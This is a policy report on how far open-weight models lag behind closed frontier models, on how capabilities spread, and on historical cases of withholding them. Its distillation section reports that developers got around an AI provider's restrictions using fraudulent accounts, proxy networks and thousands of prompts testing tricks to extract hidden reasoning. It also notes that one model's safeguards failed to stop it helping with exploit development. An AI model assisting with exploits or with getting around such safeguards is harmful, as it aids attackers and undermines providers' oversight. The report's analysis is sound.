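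In cyber capabilities, the lag seems to have shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to sustain a long attack.

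These results fit the idea that open releases help later ones, but they cover only two models in one field. AISI hasn't shown that the newer models did better because of earlier releases. A greater focus on coding or more chips could have produced the same improvement.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall capabilities about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026), roughly double Epoch's four-month average. Epoch's average does not include V4 Pro, which Epoch had not scored by the end of May.

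AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says, using other organisations' data, that the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be true if open models caught up quickly until early 2025 and then stopped gaining ground. That would fit Epoch's averages, which combine very different periods.

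Open models' lag behind closed ones is different from China's lag behind the United States, though American commentators often treat them as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open models in 2023 and 2024, so the open lag in those years was partly an American company's lag behind other American companies.

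### How close is Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, after the period Epoch analysed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less. Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

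scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out what K3's benchmark results would imply. Moonshot launched it 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Opus 4.8, so the lag would be a matter of weeks. scaling01 doesn't accept this and argues that benchmarks of this kind are a poor guide to whether Chinese models have caught up. There is also a smaller correction to make. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, eleven days after the launch, and until then K3 was a closed model. For an open-weight lag, those eleven days belong in the count.

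The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the closed frontier, and his best guess is six. He notes that all its benchmark results came from running it at maximum effort, usually with far more tokens than Fable or Sol used on similar tests. He also expects it to do less well in practice than on benchmarks. He thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining, and that Moonshot partly distilled it from other models. He is judging rather than measuring the lag, but his reason for distrusting the rankings would apply whoever made the model.

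The largest measured difference is in cyber capabilities. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives K3's score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did.

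K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, setting a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploit development. The score has a wide margin of error because CAISI estimated K3's cyber ability from this benchmark alone, but tested the other models on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. The gap between 32% and 76% is probably too large to be only noise, but nobody has converted it into a lag in months.

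K3 is ahead of some of the best closed models at web design and far behind them at attacking a browser. A single figure for its lag would depend mostly on the weight given to each skill.

### Why hasn't the lag fallen?

Open models' lag behind the closed frontier has stayed at about three or four months for three years, which seems to conflict with the idea that open releases make later ones easier. Open releases may have little effect on later ones, they may help followers just enough to keep up with an accelerating frontier, or they may have effects that the lag doesn't measure.

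A faster frontier explains at least some of it, and Epoch's scores make it possible to check by how much. The capability gap between open and closed models is roughly the speed of the frontier multiplied by the lag:

$$G \approx v \times L$$

The best ECI score rose from 126.0 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It then rose to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. An open model that stayed four months behind throughout would therefore have gone from trailing by about 1 point to trailing by about 5.

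The same arithmetic explains a mismatch in Epoch's figures. At 16 points a year, the 8-point gap of early 2026 corresponds to a six-month lag, the same as Edwards and Emberson get when they don't resolve uncertainty in open models' favor.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. scaling01 reports that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the best model can. If the doubling took eight months, it could complete tasks about 70% as long. Zvi makes the same point about K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, "but the months are denser now".

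Keeping the lag constant while the frontier speeds up is an achievement, since followers have to move faster too. The scores give only limited support for crediting open releases with this. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 109.3 in February 2023, Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.1 in July 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Open models gained about 14 points a year in the first period and 13 in the second. That pace is quick, but it didn't accelerate as it would have under the simplest version of a self-reinforcing process.

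That comparison is weak because ECI points don't measure effort. In the first period, open developers were catching up with a level that OpenAI had already shown to be possible, while in the second they were trying to match reasoning models that had just appeared. Thirteen points may therefore have been harder to gain in 2025 than in 2023. If so, earlier open releases, more computing power or closed models' outputs could have helped open developers gain them.

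The lag also doesn't measure how close other open models are to the best one. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the best open model from any other developer scored almost 9 points lower. In February 2026, four developers (Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek) had open models within 2 points of each other. A few months earlier, after testing Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI had found that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. A release could help three more companies reach the open frontier without changing its average lag behind the closed one. Any one company's decision to hold back would then matter less, because several others could supply a similar model.

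### The lag without DeepSeek

One way to test whether a developer's releases mattered is to recalculate the lag without them. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the scores and release dates in Epoch's May 2026 table. It leaves out every DeepSeek model and applies the simple rule to each day of 2025.

DeepSeek is a good candidate because R1 was such a large step. R1 scored 139.9 when it came out on 20 January, 34 days after OpenAI's o1, the first closed model to score that high. Without DeepSeek, the best open model on that day would have been Microsoft's Phi-4, with 131.2, a level closed models first reached with o1-preview in September 2024. The table shows the average lag in each part of the year, rounded to whole days.

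| Period in 2025 | Best open model | Average lag | Best open model without DeepSeek | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 January | DeepSeek-V3 | 120 days | Phi-4 | 120 days |
| 20 January–28 April | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 days | Phi-4, then Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 179 days |
| 29 April–24 July | DeepSeek-R1, then its May update | 176 days | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, then Kimi K2 | 176 days |
| 25 July–31 December | Qwen3-235B (July version), then DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 days | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 180 days |
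| Whole year | | 149 days | | 175 days |

Without DeepSeek, the lag would have been more than twice as long for 99 days, until Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, which scored 139.7, almost the same as DeepSeek's R1. Over the whole year, the average lag would have been 26 days longer, about 5.8 months instead of 4.9. Assuming everything else had stayed the same, R1 gave the public this level of capability about three months before another open model would have.

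But without DeepSeek's models, later models might have been different too. The method removes DeepSeek's models but keeps whatever later models took from them. Kimi K2 used DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and Alibaba had three months to study R1 before releasing Qwen3. Alibaba had already published a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in November 2024, two months before R1, and it is unknown how much R1 helped with Qwen3. For each month that R1 sped up Qwen3's April release, the average lag without DeepSeek would be about 8 days longer, and longer still if R1 also sped up the July version.

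The calculation has errors in the other direction too. Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025, but Epoch's table has no ECI score for it. If it was nearly as good as R1, the gap that DeepSeek filled lasted about six weeks instead of fourteen. The calculation also assumes that closed developers would have released the same models on the same dates without R1. If R1 pushed them to move faster, removing it would also slow the frontier and shorten the lag.

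Removing Moonshot from the 2026 data has a larger effect, raising the average lag between 1 January and 28 May from 213 days to 274, or from seven months to nine. Epoch's stricter method gives six months for the same period, so the increase is more reliable than either average. Moonshot was barely ahead of its rivals for much of that time, but small differences in score can correspond to large differences in lag. Its Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 147.4, a gap of less than one point on the index, but closed models first reached those scores about two months apart.

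The 2026 result is also less certain. Epoch's table doesn't list GLM-5.1's access terms. The calculation counts it as open, but if it was closed, removing Moonshot would have a larger effect. The table also has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days after Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and may have been close to it in capability. If it was as good as K2.6, removing Moonshot would have a smaller effect.

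In both years, losing one leading open developer would have set back what the public could download by weeks or a few months, and other companies had models good enough to limit the loss. This gives some support to the claim that no single developer's restraint changes very much, but the support is weaker than it looks because those companies had already had months to learn from the releases of the developer assumed lost.

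## Would the same capabilities have spread by other routes?

The record without DeepSeek or Moonshot still includes every other open developer. Defenders of the futility claim can also argue that capabilities would spread even if nobody published weights near the frontier. Followers could train on closed models' answers, match last year's capabilities with less computing power, and learn from papers, new employees and stolen files.

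### Copying closed models through their APIs

Closed companies forbid customers to copy a frontier model by distillation, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Yet in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another took its place.

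The developers collected more than answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provided rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower using this method can therefore start learning from a frontier model almost as soon as it is released.

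Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

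Judging by these figures, the three relied on Claude to very different degrees. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it prepared with its own R1 to train smaller models. Unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude was probably not DeepSeek's main source of training data. DeepSeek may have relied more heavily on other companies' models, though.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It claimed that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen team had made over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

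The campaign continued after Anthropic exposed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. That is about 1.6 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic claims that the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

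According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and practice environments and to research model architecture. Ryan Greenblatt noted that a closed developer could refuse to give rivals this kind of help, but Alibaba seems to have got it anyway.

Closed developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning. One developer responded by sending Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the developer then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of using Claude to answer requests sent to its own Kimi models and keeping the exchanges for training.

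### Did Moonshot distil Claude Fable 5?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of developing the model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. But Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

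Moonshot had not responded when Hamit (2026) reported the accusation the next day in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. The company later denied the accusation, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes a sarcastic post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Other critics called the accusation political or reckless and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

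The timing is a good argument against part of the accusation. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters normally takes far longer than a few weeks, so Fable can't have been used to pretrain K3. But post-training comes last, and fine-tuning on collected answers can be quick. By scaling01's dates, the two launches were 37 days apart, not 15. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a developer could collect about 45 million exchanges in 15 days and over 100 million in 37. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable to finish K3, but if it did, most of K3's abilities must still have come from somewhere else.

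Some evidence connects Kimi K3 to Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3's output identified the model as Claude, and an analysis by Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, in which a significant share of K3's answers did the same. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but the text could have come from the web or from older Claude models, which Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling in February.

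In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. Anthropic reported in the same month that one distillation case had involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public, so the model was probably Fable.

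The advisory names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. That is hard to reconcile with the small number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, although Anthropic could only count what it detected on its own models. The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have been counting later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't fit the period they give either.

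These disputes are about how much distillation contributed. There is much better evidence that it happens on a large scale. Distillation doesn't require anyone to publish weights, but it does require a closed company to sell access to its best models. All the attacks that Anthropic detected after February were on models that anyone in a supported country could use. It detected none on the Mythos models, which had restricted access. If the restriction explains this, a closed developer can largely prevent distillation by choosing its customers, though it would lose much of its revenue. Anthropic could also have missed some attempts.

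Distillation also has limits. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, estimated that it can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, but not level with them. A gap of a few months may still be small enough to support the futility claim.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper

A follower can also wait, without using anyone else's model. Developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing by cleaning their training data, using more efficient designs such as mixture-of-experts, and improving post-training. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability therefore falls each year, and a model that only the richest companies could afford to train becomes affordable to many others. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further.

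In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about six a year, with wide uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much faster fall, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in computing between the first model to reach a level and the later models that match it using the least computing.

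That definition probably explains much of the difference. The first developer to reach a level doesn't know which approach will work and may get there with a large, expensive training run. Later developers know the level is reachable, and they can train on text written by stronger models. An estimate based only on the followers that used the least computing will therefore show a faster fall than one that averages over many models. Both kinds of estimate are also uncertain because closed companies rarely publish how much computing they used.

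The speed determines how long a follower has to wait. Suppose the leader reached some level of capability with a certain amount of computing, and a follower can afford only $1/k$ of that amount. If the computing needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the follower can reach the same level after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

years. The table gives the wait in months for several followers.

| Follower's computing, as a share of the leader's | Falls 6-fold a year | Falls 16-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
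|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

Epoch measured a lag of four to six months for open models, roughly what the table gives for followers with a third of the leaders' computing. Followers with only a tenth would need something close to MIRI's fastest rate for the lag to be that short. The leaders' budgets are mostly secret, so it is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth. Followers whose budgets are growing would also wait less than the table indicates.

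The leaders use the same savings to go further, so a follower who reaches last year's frontier hasn't caught up with this year's. This gap matters for competition between companies, but it matters less for safety if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In that case the important date is when the follower's model reaches the dangerous level, however far ahead the leader is.

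### Papers, people and theft

Published papers can spread a method even when the weights are not released. If DeepSeek had described V3's architecture in its technical report but kept the model to itself, Moonshot could still have copied the design for Kimi K2, although it would have had no working code to reuse and no way to test the original. But papers rarely explain which experiments failed. Engineers who change companies carry some of that knowledge with them, whether or not their employers release weights.

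Theft is the only one of these routes that can deliver the finished model. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 came close to this, since Meta had given the weights only to approved researchers. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, but that probably wouldn't stop a capable thief. Anthropic describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from a single technology provider, and Russian-speaking spies who stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Neither group stole a frontier model, and a government that did steal one would have good reason to keep it secret, so theft by a state might give one rival the capability without spreading it further.

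### How independent are these routes?

Distillation, cheaper training and published ideas all work without open releases, but in practice followers combine them with open releases. For Kimi K2, for example, Moonshot took the architecture from DeepSeek's open model, improved on a published optimiser, pretrained the model itself and, if the American agencies are right, also trained it on answers from the closed GPT-4o. There is no obvious way to tell how much each route contributed.

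Distillers also need a model to train, so the Stanford group that made Alpaca needed Meta's weights as well as an OpenAI model's answers. Without open base models, a university or a small company could still buy a closed model's answers but would have no strong model to train on them. The large Chinese developers pretrain their own models, so they depend on open bases much less, though they may still use open models as teachers. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling models including GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published with open weights, but they don't indicate how much Moonshot learned from it.

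The falling need for computing isn't independent of open releases either. Some of the savings come from designs and software that open developers published, such as DeepSeek's compressed memory of earlier text and its library for moving data between chips. MIRI's faster estimate is particularly likely to include such help, because developers who are catching up benefit most from other people's work. If those developers also trained on a stronger model's answers, MIRI's rate already includes some gains from distillation, and adding distillation separately would count them twice.

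The formula for the follower's wait shows how much this could matter. If open releases account for a share $s$ of the yearly improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, the wait without them becomes

$$t' = \frac{t}{1-s}$$

If $s$ is one half, the yearly fall is 4-fold instead of 16-fold, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power waits 20 months instead of 10. If $s$ is one tenth, the wait grows by only about a month. The futility claim holds only if $s$ is small, and I know of no measurement of $s$.

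 Moonshot's mixture of sources for K2 shows why it would be hard to estimate.

Companies might also publish fewer papers if open releases stopped. A company that publishes its weights reveals the design anyway, so it gives up little by describing it in a paper, while a company that keeps its weights closed has more to protect. The closed company would also lose the outside developers who improve an open model for free, a benefit that the law professor Chinmayi Sharma describes in the GZERO Media article.

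### What would remain without near-frontier open releases?

If every developer stopped publishing near-frontier weights now, companies like Moonshot and Alibaba would probably lose the least. They would still have their own pretrained models, their engineers and the papers already published. They could also train on answers from the best American models for as long as American companies sold access to them. They would lose new open designs to copy and new open models whose full output probabilities they could train on. That might delay them by some months.

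The public would lose more, because distillation and cheaper training give a capability to the developer who does the training, and that developer can keep the weights private. Customers could still rent the model. Kimi K3 was available only for rent for its first eleven days, and demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and suspended new registrations, according to The Insider. A rented model with weak safeguards can still help an attacker, but only while its owner keeps the attacker's account open and has enough chips to run the model.

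People without a large training budget would have to use existing open models until training became cheap enough. By the same formula, a group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's computing power would wait about five years at Epoch's rate and a little over two years at MIRI's fastest. Both figures assume that the savings continue at very small budgets, which is doubtful, and that followers would learn just as quickly without new open models to study.

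## What happened when scientists or developers held back?

Nobody has ever stopped every near-frontier release at once. But scientists and companies have held back particular discoveries and models, often while others told them it was pointless. We can compare four of these cases by who held back, who thought it futile, how long the capability stayed contained, and what ended the containment.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

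In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. A bomb or a reactor needs a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons, or how many.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, had been worrying about chain reactions for more than five years. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, Szilard wrote on 2 February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he correctly believed to be studying fission. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if anyone in New York agreed on a plan. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia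 University, wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention that anyone wanted secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had just found the same thing. German troops had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and Szilard pressed his colleagues to keep the result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. When he saw the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

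On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to ask whether Joliot's team would delay its papers too. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared. They still mainly needed the French to agree.

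Many of the physicists involved thought the attempt at secrecy was futile. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along. Weisskopf himself remembered it as "a hopeless thing" that they had to try. Joliot's team found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, and expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Joliot also opposed secrecy in principle, and the team feared losing research money if someone else published first.

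The French also thought the news was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had observed the same neutrons before they did. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, citing the news report. Szilard explained the mistake the next day, but Joliot still decided to publish, so by Biggs's test the false report probably didn't cause the decision.

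Joliot's team made a more important mistake in assuming that physicists everywhere were working on the neutron question. Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia. That group was the rival most likely to publish first, and it was offering to wait. The French had little reason to trust the offer, since they had heard nothing about secrecy from Fermi and knew of the plan only through two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

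George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had to decide whether to publish. He didn't know how much support Szilard had gathered outside France. He concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers went to press. On 22 April, a French paper estimated three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). An estimate had therefore stayed out of print for about five weeks after the Columbia group made its own. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson read the French paper and decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union, but the evidence there is weaker.

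A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went much better. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans had not. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor might work. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he did so after Pegram asked him to.

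German scientists later measured the same property and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart believes that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Keeping it secret worked partly by luck, since a correct German measurement would have made the secrecy useless.

The censorship became general after a mistake in June 1940. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published a discovery that was the first step towards plutonium, a bomb material, because they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee showed the sensitive ones only to a small number of researchers and promised to publish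 them eventually with their original dates, so that authors wouldn't lose credit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, before the war became so desperate.

Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in December 1940, but its letters to the *Physical Review* stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021). By then the bombs dropped on Japan had shown everyone that such weapons worked. According to Physics Today (2012), scientists who had helped build them argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Nine University of Pennsylvania physicists who had not worked on the project used the government's published report to work out further details, and had a book manuscript ready by early 1946. The Soviet Union,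 helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model maliciously, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

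Most academic language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said the model was nothing special, and others said OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people would misuse their models.

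OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). To decide when to release each version, OpenAI considered how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of a similar model called Grover had explicitly adopted staged releases. In a post called *Addendum*, another replicator explained why he was keeping his copy private. It was weaker than OpenAI's smallest version, but he thought someone could save computing power by training it further, and he didn't want to undermine his message.

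Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, made the full-size copy of GPT-2 that became public. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The students got most of what they needed by adapting the code for Grover, which its developers had published while keeping their largest models private.

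Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy for GPT-2 made sense only if the model was hard to copy, and that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could copy it. They also wanted to help defenders, since large models were the best tools for detecting generated text. They had good evidence that others could copy GPT-2, but at least five groups had already done so without publishing the full model. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook 2025) portrays Gokaslan and Cohen as copying the model to prove a point, with publication as part of the proof.

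Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it. OpenAI said it did so because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and because people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). It added that researchers could use the weights to improve detection, and that other developers could learn from a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI also accepted that motivated people could replicate such models anyway.

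The students' release can't have been the main reason OpenAI published the full model, because OpenAI had already said in August that it planned to do so within a few months. The plan allowed for changes if partners found serious problems, but OpenAI went ahead even after one partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI found little misuse of any version, so the episode is better evidence of how long developers can hold back than of what harm they prevent by doing so.

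### GPT-3, 2020–2022

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an API but never published the weights. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, late 2022), Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread.

Google's sister company DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 but kept it private. Cottier counts Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, as the first openly available model to match it. OPT-175B only just qualified, because its accuracy over 14 tests was about 2% lower on average and Cottier's limit was 2%. Meta also gave the weights only to approved researchers. Later in 2022, anyone could download a similar model called BLOOM, but Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November no freely downloadable model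 was clearly better than GPT-3. By that stricter definition, the capability stayed contained for more than 29 months.

Computing power was the largest obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, followed by experience in training large models. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million including experiments and failed attempts. Better chips account for much of the drop. As far as Cottier could tell, every developer of a comparable model in the two years between the two models was, or worked with, a company with more than $10 million in capital. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

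Google and DeepMind already had the computing power and the engineers, but Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and that making them bigger would predictably make them better. OpenAI gave them this insight by publishing its results, even though it didn't release the model's weights. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, another developer would have taken about six more months to reach the same point, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI seems to have held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks these delays probably slowed the spread of these capabilities significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

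Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most, followed by donated computing from other organisations, then open tools for training large models. OpenAI's published training settings saved followers an estimated 8% of the computing they would otherwise have needed. A lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI's smaller model by about two months and Meta's model by about two weeks. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which related tools, data and smaller models spread first and make it easier to reproduce a model that remains closed.

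The factors Cottier ranks do not include a belief that holding back was futile. The strongest followers copied GPT-3 because OpenAI had shown that it worked. This would count against the self-fulfilling explanation if the ranking were reliable, but Cottier warns that it rests on a few cases from one narrow field and that many of his estimates could be off by a large factor.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, 2026

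Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model widely. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, the terms were $100 million in free credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised to report on progress after 90 days.

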